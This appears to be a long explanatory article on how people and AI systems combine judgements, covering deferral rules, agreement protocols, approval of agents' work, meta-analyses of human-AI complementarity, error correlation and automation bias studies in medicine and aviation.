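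They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical AI that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the AI considered only its own uncertainty, it would pass these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patients would be better off with the AI's uncertain answer. Similarly, if the doctor is biased and tends to misjudge a group of patients, the AI should pass on fewer of their cases.

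Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when every mistake costs the same:

defer if P(the person is right on this case) ≥ P(the AI's best guess is right on this case)

If the AI is 75% sure of its reading and the radiologist is right about 85% of similar scans, the scan goes to her. On another kind of scan, the AI is only 60% sure, but she is right only 55% of the time, so the AI's reading is used. The hospital can also add a cost for her time, which makes the software defer to her less often.

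In practice, the software has to estimate these probabilities from records of the expert's past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag do this by treating "send it to the expert" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. The AI then learns to diagnose and to defer at the same time, which matters when it can't be good at everything. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients. A simple AI trained by itself has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If its training takes the expert into account, it can leave the larger group to her and concentrate on the smaller one.

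One weakness of the rule is that it relies on the person's past record. Amin and colleagues note that researchers studying deferral treat the way a person decides as fixed. But a radiologist who now sees only the scans that are difficult for the software might work differently than when she saw the usual mixture, so her old error rates could be misleading.

Deferral divides the caseload between the AI and the radiologist, so each diagnosis comes from only one of them. The radiologist has to understand the cases she receives as well as she would without any AI. No person looks at the cases the AI diagnoses, so nobody has to understand them.

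In a less drastic variant, the AI narrows the options and the person chooses. Instead of "cyst", for example, the AI might offer "cyst or benign tumour" for one scan and four possibilities for a harder one. Developers can adjust the lists so that they contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites experimental evidence that people can be more accurate with such a set than with a single suggestion. It proposes that the person and the AI build the set together. The AI should add right answers the person missed, without removing right answers she already had.

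When the system gives the radiologist a set of several possible diagnoses, she has to decide between them, so she still does part of the diagnosis herself. A set with one entry is ordinary advice. If the system only lets her choose from the set, she can't give the correct diagnosis when the set omits it.

### Exchanging estimates until they agree

The radiologist and the AI could also take turns. She gives an estimate, the AI responds with its own, she revises hers, and so on until the two match. The theory behind this began with *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which proves that two people's estimates must be equal under two conditions, even if the estimates rest on quite different information. The first condition is that the two people have the same *prior*, which means that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. The second is that their current estimates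 are *common knowledge*, which means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that the radiologist's estimate is 70% and the AI's is 80%. Consider all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge. The radiologist can tell some of them apart, but her estimate is 70% in every one, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. So the chance of cancer across the whole set is 70%. By the same argument for the AI, the chance is 80%. With one shared prior, it can't be both, so the two estimates can't differ if they are common knowledge.

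Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. One person privately sees a toss come up heads and gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. The other sees another toss come up tails and gives 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their probability to 1/2.

Aumann then changes the example so that neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen. Someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3, so the other person can no longer work out the evidence from the number. Aumann expects the two to revise their estimates somewhat, though not necessarily to the same figure at once. If they keep announcing their revised estimates, these must eventually become equal.

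He also admits that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, and suggests that this may be because people make systematic errors when they turn evidence into probabilities. Later researchers therefore looked for weaker conditions. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two ideal reasoners can quickly reach approximate agreement, however much information each holds. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to a person and an AI who need not be ideal reasoners. In its example, a doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch, while the AI has learned from far more patients than she will ever see.

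The main condition is *conversation calibration*. For example, when the doctor's last estimate was 40% and the AI responded with 60%, the AI is calibrated if 60% of all such patients turn out to have the disease. The doctor's responses to the AI have to meet the same standard.

This condition leads to agreement because every large disagreement makes the estimates more accurate. When a calibrated response differs from the previous estimate by 20 points, the average squared error falls by 0.2², or 0.04. The error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't go on for long. Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor's and the AI's estimates come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, on all but a fraction δ of days. To get within 10 points on 90% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds. Real exchanges could be much shorter than this worst case, but a busy clinic wouldn't adopt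 the method on the guarantee alone. If the two exchange recommended actions instead, such as "biopsy" or "wait", ε measures how much worse each considers the other's choice, and the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds with the same figures.

An algorithm can adjust almost any AI's responses until they are calibrated in this sense, but it can't adjust the doctor's, so we have to assume that hers meet the condition. Meeting the condition is also weak evidence that she is thinking. If the AI's first estimates are already calibrated, a doctor who just repeats them meets it too. The two then agree at once, but her own knowledge of the patient has no effect on the result.

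Even when both parties do use their evidence, they can agree without learning anything from each other. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give an example with two pieces of information that can each be 0 or 1. A medical version would be a drug that is dangerous for patients who have exactly one of two genetic markers and safe for everyone else. Half of all patients have each marker, and having one doesn't make the other more or less likely. The doctor has only the test result for the first marker, and the AI has only the result for the second. Each puts the danger at 50%, so they agree immediately, but the two results together would have shown for certain whether the drug was safe for the patient.

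Agreement on an action is no more reliable than agreement on a number. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs games in which perfect play would achieve almost the maximum score. The players nevertheless agree from the start on a poor answer because it would score slightly higher if it were right, and exchanging recommendations never changes their choice.

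Agreement is a better guide to the truth when each party's evidence is informative by itself. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement implies accuracy under a condition called "rectangle substitutes". Roughly, one party's evidence is a substitute if it becomes less valuable once you have the other's. The genetic markers are the opposite, since each result is useless without the other. Collina, Gupta and colleagues use a related condition, which requires that whenever the combined evidence could improve on a constant guess, at least one party's evidence can improve on it a little. Under this condition, their protocol does as well as the best model in a chosen class that has access to both parties' evidence.

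These results are about accuracy, however, and they hold even though neither party sees the other's evidence. The protocols were designed for cases where one party couldn't make sense of that evidence. After the exchange, a doctor might have an excellent estimate of 65% that reflects thousands of patient records, without knowing what in those records raised or lowered it. She needs enough understanding to revise her estimate sensibly, but she doesn't have to gain any more from the exchange.

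A person's conversation with a large language model can include reasons as well as numbers. The agreement theorems don't guarantee that the person will understand those reasons, or that those reasons produced the AI's estimate.

### Approving an AI agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out several steps of work by itself. Suppose a hospital manager asks one whether a new booking system has shortened waiting times. The agent finds the records, chooses which clinics to include, decides how to treat cancelled appointments, picks the months to compare, runs the statistics and writes a memo. The memo concludes that waiting times have fallen and recommends extending the booking system to other clinics. The manager reads the memo, perhaps asks for a change, and approves it.

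A radiologist who gets advice on a scan can still look at the scan and decide for herself what it shows. But to form her own judgement about waiting times, the manager would have to go through the records and repeat much of the analysis, which is the work she was trying to avoid. So she is likely to answer the easier question of whether the memo seems reasonable, and she can do that without forming her own view on whether the booking system works.

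The memo also leaves out most of the decisions behind it. If the agent made ten choices with two defensible options each, there were 1,024 possible analyses, and the manager sees the result of one. Some of the others might have shown no improvement. Even if she confirms that every number in the memo is correct, she won't discover this unless she knows what the choices were.

Nobody can calculate a weight of advice for her approval because she had no initial estimate. Radiologists who edit AI-drafted reports have a milder version of this problem, since they can see the image. Turchi and colleagues note that it is hard to track who contributed what to such decisions, and they want evaluators to check whether a system reduces people to "rubber-stampers".

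The manager contributes more if she steers the work as it happens. She might choose the months herself because she knows a flu outbreak distorted the winter figures, or tell the agent to leave out a clinic that was closed for repairs. She would then have used her own judgement on those points, even if she never formed a judgement about the final answer. But she can only steer the choices she knows about, and if the agent makes them without asking, she gets only the finished memo.

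She can approve the memo with a click, without understanding the analysis. To approve it on good grounds, she would need to know which of the agent's choices could have reversed the conclusion if made differently, and why the choices it made were reasonable.

| Structure | What goes in | Who sees what, and when | What comes out | Understanding required of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging by a rule | A separate answer from each party | Neither party sees the other's answer before giving its own | A vote or a combined probability | Enough to judge the case alone; none of the AI's contribution |
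| Advice | The AI's answer and the person's own evidence | The person sees the AI's answer, either before or after forming her own | The person's decision | Enough to weigh the AI's evidence against her own and notice overlap |
| Deferral | The case, and records of how well each party does on similar ones | The AI sees every case; the person sees only those sent to her | One party's answer | Full understanding of the cases she gets; none of the rest |
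| Exchange of estimates | Each party's estimates or recommended actions, over several rounds | Each sees the other's estimates, but not the evidence behind them | An estimate or action that both accept | Enough to revise her estimate sensibly; none of the AI's evidence |
| Agent's work, with approval | The person's instructions and the agent's many choices | The person sees the finished work, and earlier steps only if she steers | Work that the person has approved | Almost none to approve; a great deal to approve on good grounds |

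## When is the joint judgement more accurate than either party alone?

None of these arrangements guarantees that the joint judgement will be more accurate than either party alone. In experiments so far, people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues established this in 2024 with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some experiments compared several set-ups, so there were 370 results to pool.

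Some of the experiments measured accuracy, and others measured errors or quality. The researchers put the results on one scale using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average). For example, if radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

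Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the two parties (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For the radiologists, that would mean scoring about 6 points higher than they did alone and about 2 points lower than the better party.

The gain over people alone is less impressive than it looks. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies the AI was already more accurate than people, so participants could have improved just by always following it. There were also signs that journals had favoured studies in which the AI helped people, though Vaccaro and colleagues found no such signs when comparing joint judgements with those of the better party alone.

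### Which party was stronger, and at what

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both parties when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46 against the better party), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This would fit the experiment on birds and hotel reviews, where the joint judgement was more accurate than either party alone only for the birds, the task on which people were more accurate than the AI.

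A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, and people often stick to their own answers. A radiologist who is more accurate than the AI and ignores it completely already matches the better party, so a few good corrections are enough for complementarity. A less accurate radiologist who ignores the AI falls short of it by the full gap in their accuracy. Two radiologists who are equally good at judging when to trust an AI could therefore get opposite results.

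The kind of task mattered too. The combination did worse than the better party in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but better in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, lists diagnosing patients and forecasting demand as decision tasks, and summarising social media posts as a creation task. It adds that in many creative tasks the combinations were often better than either party.

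Combining people and AI may not have improved performance on creation tasks. Only 34 of the 370 results came from these tasks, and the confidence interval for their average gain runs from −0.09 to 0.48. But the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically reliable, so people and AI together seem to fare better at creating than at deciding.

One possible reason is that some parts of creative work suit people and others suit AI. A person might decide what a picture should show and leave the AI to fill in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so one answer was redundant whenever they agreed. Only three of the experiments divided the task between them in advance. These showed a small average gain over the better party (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

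The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so a hospital can't use the average to predict how its own system will perform. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that most of the experiments left out features such as telling participants whether they had been right, so the results may not show the best that people can do with practice.

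### Newer AI, same pattern

AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that many of the pooled experiments used simple classifiers, and that the results may not apply to work with current systems.

*AutoAnalysis*, the later study of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, partly answers this. It covers almost entirely different experiments, and its October 2026 version shows the same pattern. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better party alone (g = −0.35). When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to g = −0.20.

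However, the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, so we can't tell from the other 397 whether the person improved on the AI's work or made it worse. The study also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used older models than people were using in October 2026.

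In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better relative to both people alone and the better party when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The AI also outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks. If the same was true of the older experiments, it would help explain why combinations did worse at decisions. These comparisons are exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

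*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of people approving an AI agent's work. AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the numbers. The researchers and a second AI, from a different family of models, each checked 30 papers at each stage. The second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on whether to include a paper. The researchers describe their checks as small and warn that different models could make similar errors. The exact figures are therefore provisional, but reassuringly, the earlier meta-analysis, which people carried out themselves, reached a similar conclusion.

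### How shared errors limit the gain

Combinations fall short partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each sort the same 100 scans into "cancer" and "no cancer", and each is right on 80. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 64 scans (80% of 80) and both wrong on 4 (20% of 20). They disagree on the other 32, and exactly one of them is right on each.

Unless someone rejects an answer that both parties gave, the joint judgement can improve accuracy only in cases where they disagree. If the radiologist settled the disagreements by tossing a coin, she would get about 16 of them right, for a total of 80, and the AI would not have improved her accuracy. If she picked the right answer in three out of four disagreements, she would get 24 right, for a total of 88.

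Now suppose that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they are always wrong on the same scans. They then both get 12 scans wrong, halfway between the 4 at a correlation of 0 and the 20 at a correlation of 1. They both get 72 right and disagree on 16. With the same skill at settling disagreements, the radiologist gets 12 of those 16 right and reaches 84, so she gains half as much as before from an equally accurate AI.

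For two equally accurate judges:

joint accuracy = accuracy of each + share of cases in dispute × (share of disputes settled correctly − ½)

If a person and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32% of the questions. If whoever settles those disagreements is right 75% of the time, the joint accuracy is 0.80 + 0.32 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.88. The gain is zero if the two never disagree, or if the person settling the disagreements is right only half the time.

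It is harder for a joint judgement to be more accurate than either party alone when one party is stronger. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 scans and the radiologist on 80, with unrelated errors, they disagree on 26 scans and the AI is right on 18 of them. Always following the AI would settle 69% of the disagreements correctly, so she has to settle more than 69% correctly to improve on the AI alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 14 scans, the AI is right on 12 of them, and she has to settle more than 86% correctly.

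| Accuracy alone | Error correlation | Scans in dispute, out of 100 | Total right if three in four disputes are settled correctly | Better party alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 0 | 32 | 88 | 80 |
| 80 and 80 | 0.5 | 16 | 84 | 80 |
| 80 and 90 | 0 | 26 | 91.5 | 90 |
| 80 and 90 | 0.5 | 14 | 88.5 | 90 |

In the last row, a radiologist who is right in three out of four disagreements still makes the result worse than the AI's own.

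Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how closely people and machines resemble each other. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

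The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations describe how similarly two judges rated the possible labels, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.5 in the example. Some pictures that almost every person got wrong were easy for the networks, and vice versa.

Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as complementary if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The usual comparison is with one person or one network, which lacks the benefit of a second opinion. This test suits a hospital that already has two readers for each scan and wants to know whether to replace one of them with a program. A program that is less accurate than a radiologist can still be a better second reader than another radiologist, because it makes different mistakes.

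But the mixed pairs won only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. The researchers calculated that if the two had made unrelated errors, the pairs could have won with a wider, though still limited, gap in accuracy. The networks are now old, and current systems may resemble people more or less closely.

The statistical model could combine the answers without being influenced by seeing one of them first, which is harder for a person taking advice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models such a person mathematically and finds that the more her information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI capability in which combining the two is worthwhile. With more overlap, the AI has to be more capable to help her at all, but a less capable AI can outperform the pair on its own.

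### Why confidence is not enough

Following whoever is more confident settles many disagreements correctly, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that it can't be relied on, even if each party's confidence exactly matches how often it is right.

They assume that both parties are calibrated. For example, when the radiologist gives a scan a 90% chance of showing cancer, it does so 90% of the time. They then consider every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a "yes" or "no". Their standard is low, since a rule only has to avoid doing worse than the *less* accurate party.

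The theorem states that any rule that always meets this standard must, in effect, follow the same party every time. The only real exception is when the other party is completely certain, giving a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident party can therefore all do worse than every party involved.

An invented set of 120 scans shows how this can happen:

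| Scans | Radiologist's chance of cancer | AI's chance of cancer | Scans that show cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

Both parties are calibrated. The radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 90% on 100 scans, of which 90 show cancer, and at 40% on 20 scans, of which 8 do. The same is true of the AI. If each answers "cancer" whenever the chance is above 50%, each is right on 102 of the 120 scans, or 85%. If the hospital follows whoever is more confident, it is wrong on all 20 scans where they disagree and right on only 92 scans overall, or 77%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers.

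The radiologist's 90% is accurate across all the scans she gives that figure, but far too high for those where the AI gives 40%. Neither party can discover this from its own record. Someone with both records could see that the patient never had cancer when the two disagreed this way, and get all 20 right.

Peng and colleagues conclude that a successful combination needs either unrelated errors or information about how the two parties' answers are related. We cannot assume that a person and an AI looking at the same scan make unrelated errors, but methods such as learning to defer use past cases to learn how their answers are related.

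The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show how often real scans resemble the invented ones. It also covers only rules based solely on the two probabilities. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI can look at the scan again, and may find evidence of which of them is right.

### Who corrects whom

Campagner and colleagues work out what a person's case-by-case decisions must achieve for complementarity. They start from the eight combinations of right and wrong answers in the first section's knee-scan table, and call these combinations *reliance patterns*.

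The paper defines two conditions, which concern the four patterns in which exactly one party was right:

- *Human Correction* holds if the person overrides the AI correctly more often than she overrides it wrongly.
- *Algorithmic Correction* holds if she switches to the AI's answer correctly more often than she switches wrongly.

By Theorem 1, if the final answer is always the shared answer when the person and the AI agree, there is complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. This follows because the final answers can differ from the AI's only where the person overrode it, so the gain over the AI is the number of correct overrides minus the number of wrong ones. Likewise, the gain over the person alone is the number of correct switches minus the number of wrong ones.

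The theorem therefore can't predict whether a new system will achieve complementarity, because the hospital has to collect the final answers before it can check the two conditions. It is useful for showing where a combination gains and loses accuracy.

In the knee study, the radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so Human Correction failed. They switched to the AI's answer correctly 46 times and wrongly 21 times, so Algorithmic Correction held. They also changed 11 answers that both they and the AI had right, and corrected only one that both had wrong. In total, they got 15 more answers right than on their first attempt and 46 fewer than the AI.

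*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite result. In the study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from 504 video clips, first alone and then with a real AI tool. They overrode the AI correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and switched to its answer correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times. Both conditions held, and the endoscopists and AI together were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone.

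When these endoscopists and the AI had given the same answer, the endoscopists changed it more often than the radiologists did. Their changes corrected 245 mistakes and made 173 correct answers wrong. Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply when people change shared answers, but Campagner and colleagues also prove that the two conditions are still enough if such changes do at least as much good as harm.

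They analysed seven clinical datasets. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, apply the arithmetic of disagreements to these datasets. The "share needed" is the proportion of disagreements the hospital would have settled correctly by always following the more accurate party.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Disagreements settled correctly | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
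| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% |

The last three studies showed complementarity and the first four did not. Clinicians in the small-bowel and colitis studies settled disagreements almost equally well, at 56% and 58%, but their joint judgements with the AI were narrowly less accurate than the AI alone in one study and narrowly more accurate than either party alone in the other. Two studies can therefore differ on complementarity without much difference in how well people used the AI.

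The spinal X-rays gave by far the largest gain, but they are the smallest dataset, with seven orthopaedists and 288 answers. In five of the seven studies the AI was simulated, so the experimenters controlled its mistakes. Some of the counts don't match the designs as described. For example, 12 radiologists reading 120 knee scans would give 1,440 readings, not 1,548. The table is useful for seeing how complementarity comes about, but it isn't a good basis for estimating how often that happens.

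### The "dominance trap"

In all four studies that failed, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and Human Correction did not hold. Campagner and colleagues call this a *dominance trap*. They argue that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, and warn that people who rely on it too much lose the chance to catch its mistakes.

The counts fit poorly with the idea that over-reliance was the main problem. In the knee study, clinicians gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but wrongly rejected its correct advice 238 times. The corresponding counts were 12 and 102 for the heart tracings, 75 and 649 for bleeding, and 61 and 350 for the small bowel.

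A more accurate AI gives people fewer chances to accept wrong advice, so rates are a fairer comparison than counts. In the four failed studies, when the AI was wrong, clinicians who had initially been right kept their answer between 85% and 91% of the time. When the AI was right, clinicians who had initially been wrong rejected its answer between 59% and 84% of the time.

The colorectal endoscopists adopted the AI's answer in 53% of disagreements, compared with 13% to 32% in the failed studies. They therefore kept fewer of their own correct answers (64%), but they rejected correct advice only 23% of the time, which more than made up for the loss.

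The Human Correction condition can fail even when people correct every AI mistake they can, because it compares correct overrides with wrong ones. A stronger AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct and gives more correct answers that they could wrongly override. Clinicians who keep most of their first answers will then fail the condition because they override too many of the AI's correct answers.

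There may still be a dominance trap in other settings. In all seven studies, the clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which might make people more reluctant to switch. Over-reliance could be much more common in a hospital that shows the AI's answer first. The experiments also could not show whether people become less willing to challenge a strong AI over years of working with it.

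Campagner and colleagues suggest making people commit to their own judgement first, so that they engage with the case, but the clinicians in the failed studies had already committed to theirs first. They would have benefited most from a better sense of when their first answer was likely to be wrong.

### What a gain in accuracy shows about understanding

When a joint judgement is more accurate than either party's alone, that is evidence that the disagreements were settled well. In the colorectal study, endoscopists who switched to the AI's answer were right 60% of the time. If they had switched in randomly chosen disagreements, they would have been right 42% of the time. They must have been responding to something that distinguished the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

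The endoscopists might have drawn on an understanding of the lesions. An endoscopist who sees the AI's answer could look at the surface of the growth again, notice a feature she had missed, and grasp why it matters. But she could also do well just by knowing when she is unsure. Suppose she is sure about half of her diagnoses and right in 95% of those, but right in only 65% of the rest, so her overall accuracy is 80%. The AI is right 80% of the time on both halves. If she keeps her own answer when she is sure and copies the AI's when she isn't, her accuracy rises to 87.5%, compared with 80% for either party alone, although she may understand the difficult lesions no better than before.

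Campagner and colleagues connect Human Correction with *metacognitive sensitivity*, the ability to tell when one's own judgement is likely to be right, though they add that Human Correction also depends on how the work is arranged. This ability is valuable, but it means understanding how reliable the judges are, and a person can have it without being able to explain any of the lesions.

The step that combines the two judgements may not involve a person. Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model that had no access to the pictures, only to labels, confidence ratings and a record of past answers. Its combined judgements from a person and a network were still more accurate than those from two people or two networks. The people who supplied half of the labels could presumably recognise a bear, but the model chose between their label and the network's without any understanding of bears.

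A joint judgement that is no more accurate than the better party alone is just as hard to interpret. A knee radiologist who wrongly overrode the AI may have had a good explanation for most of her diagnoses and simply underestimated how accurate the AI was.

The endoscopist who copies the AI when she is unsure also depends on it remaining as accurate as it was. If an update lowered its accuracy on her difficult cases from 80% to 60%, copying it on those cases would lower her overall accuracy to 77.5%, below what she could achieve alone, and she could not detect the change from the lesions. A colleague who understood why the AI's earlier answers were right might notice that some of the new ones made no sense. A test that planted errors in the AI's answers on difficult cases could distinguish the two endoscopists while their accuracy was still the same.

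## When do people adopt an AI's answer instead of weighing it?

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier worked with NASA, planting errors in an automated aid's advice to find out whether people would still check it against their own instruments.

In *Automation*, Skitka describes a simple flight simulation with 80 students. They had to use a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

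The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it announced nothing, and a student who missed one of these made an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. On the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. A student who followed the instruction made a *commission error*, which means acting on the aid's output when it is wrong.

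Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter obeyed all six. They still did better overall because the aid was right on the other 88 events.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
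|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the rows above it from the total.)

Students might be unusually careless, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. The pilots had similar opportunities for error and also made both kinds of error.

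### Attention and effort

In their influential review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that both kinds of error depend largely on how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch can't check them all, so she is likely to leave an aid unchecked if it is usually right. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, which gives her little reason to change the habit. When the aid does miss something, she is looking elsewhere. When it gives a wrong instruction, she may not look at the gauge, or she may look without taking in what it shows. They report that both experts and novices make these errors, and that simple practice doesn't prevent them.

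Skitka's results mostly fit this account. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, with 144 students, explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. A forewarned person can check a wrong instruction, but when the aid misses an event, nothing prompts her to check.

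However, the students with the aid did not steer measurably better, as they should have if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. They also reported trying just as hard as the others. So it is clearer that they stopped watching the gauges than what they did with the attention this freed.

### Experts reading scans and slides

Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because experts also follow wrong advice when they are looking at a single image. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) showed this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion while seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

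The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's rating was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every mammogram came with an AI rating, so we can't tell how many of the 12 wrongly rated ones the radiologists would have misjudged without it.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. The original study had found no significant effect on average. In the reanalysis, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers when they used the software, but the six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the relatively difficult ones.

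These may have been omission errors. Skilled readers can find faint cancers that the software leaves unmarked, so they stand to miss more than less skilled readers do if they search unmarked areas less carefully. The analysis was exploratory, and the estimate of the loss comes from six readers and 15 cancers, so its size is uncertain.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) also recorded each expert's answers without AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again two weeks later with a real AI's estimate on the screen. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing.

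In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, an expert moved from her earlier estimate to the AI's side of the 25% line. These switches corrected a mistake in 29 readings and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The researchers report those 38, or 7% of the 560 readings, as the rate of automation bias. The AI still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

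The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among readings where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 may have nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who estimates the same image twice without help can give one estimate above 25% and one below. A second unaided reading would have shown how often that happens.

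### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

A chatbot can answer almost any question and give a plausible reason, so people can use it to do their reasoning for them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think at first that it costs 10.

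About a third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o, a large language model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

When participants opened the chat, they followed the AI's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Futurism and other outlets reported these figures, but people opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the puzzles. Across all the puzzles for which the AI had a wrong answer ready, people read and followed it about 42% of the time. Some of them would have given the same answer without help, since people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

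The change in accuracy is a better measure of the AI's effect. People working alone were right on 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the AI were right on 71.0% when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not, so access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the people who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it.

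Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

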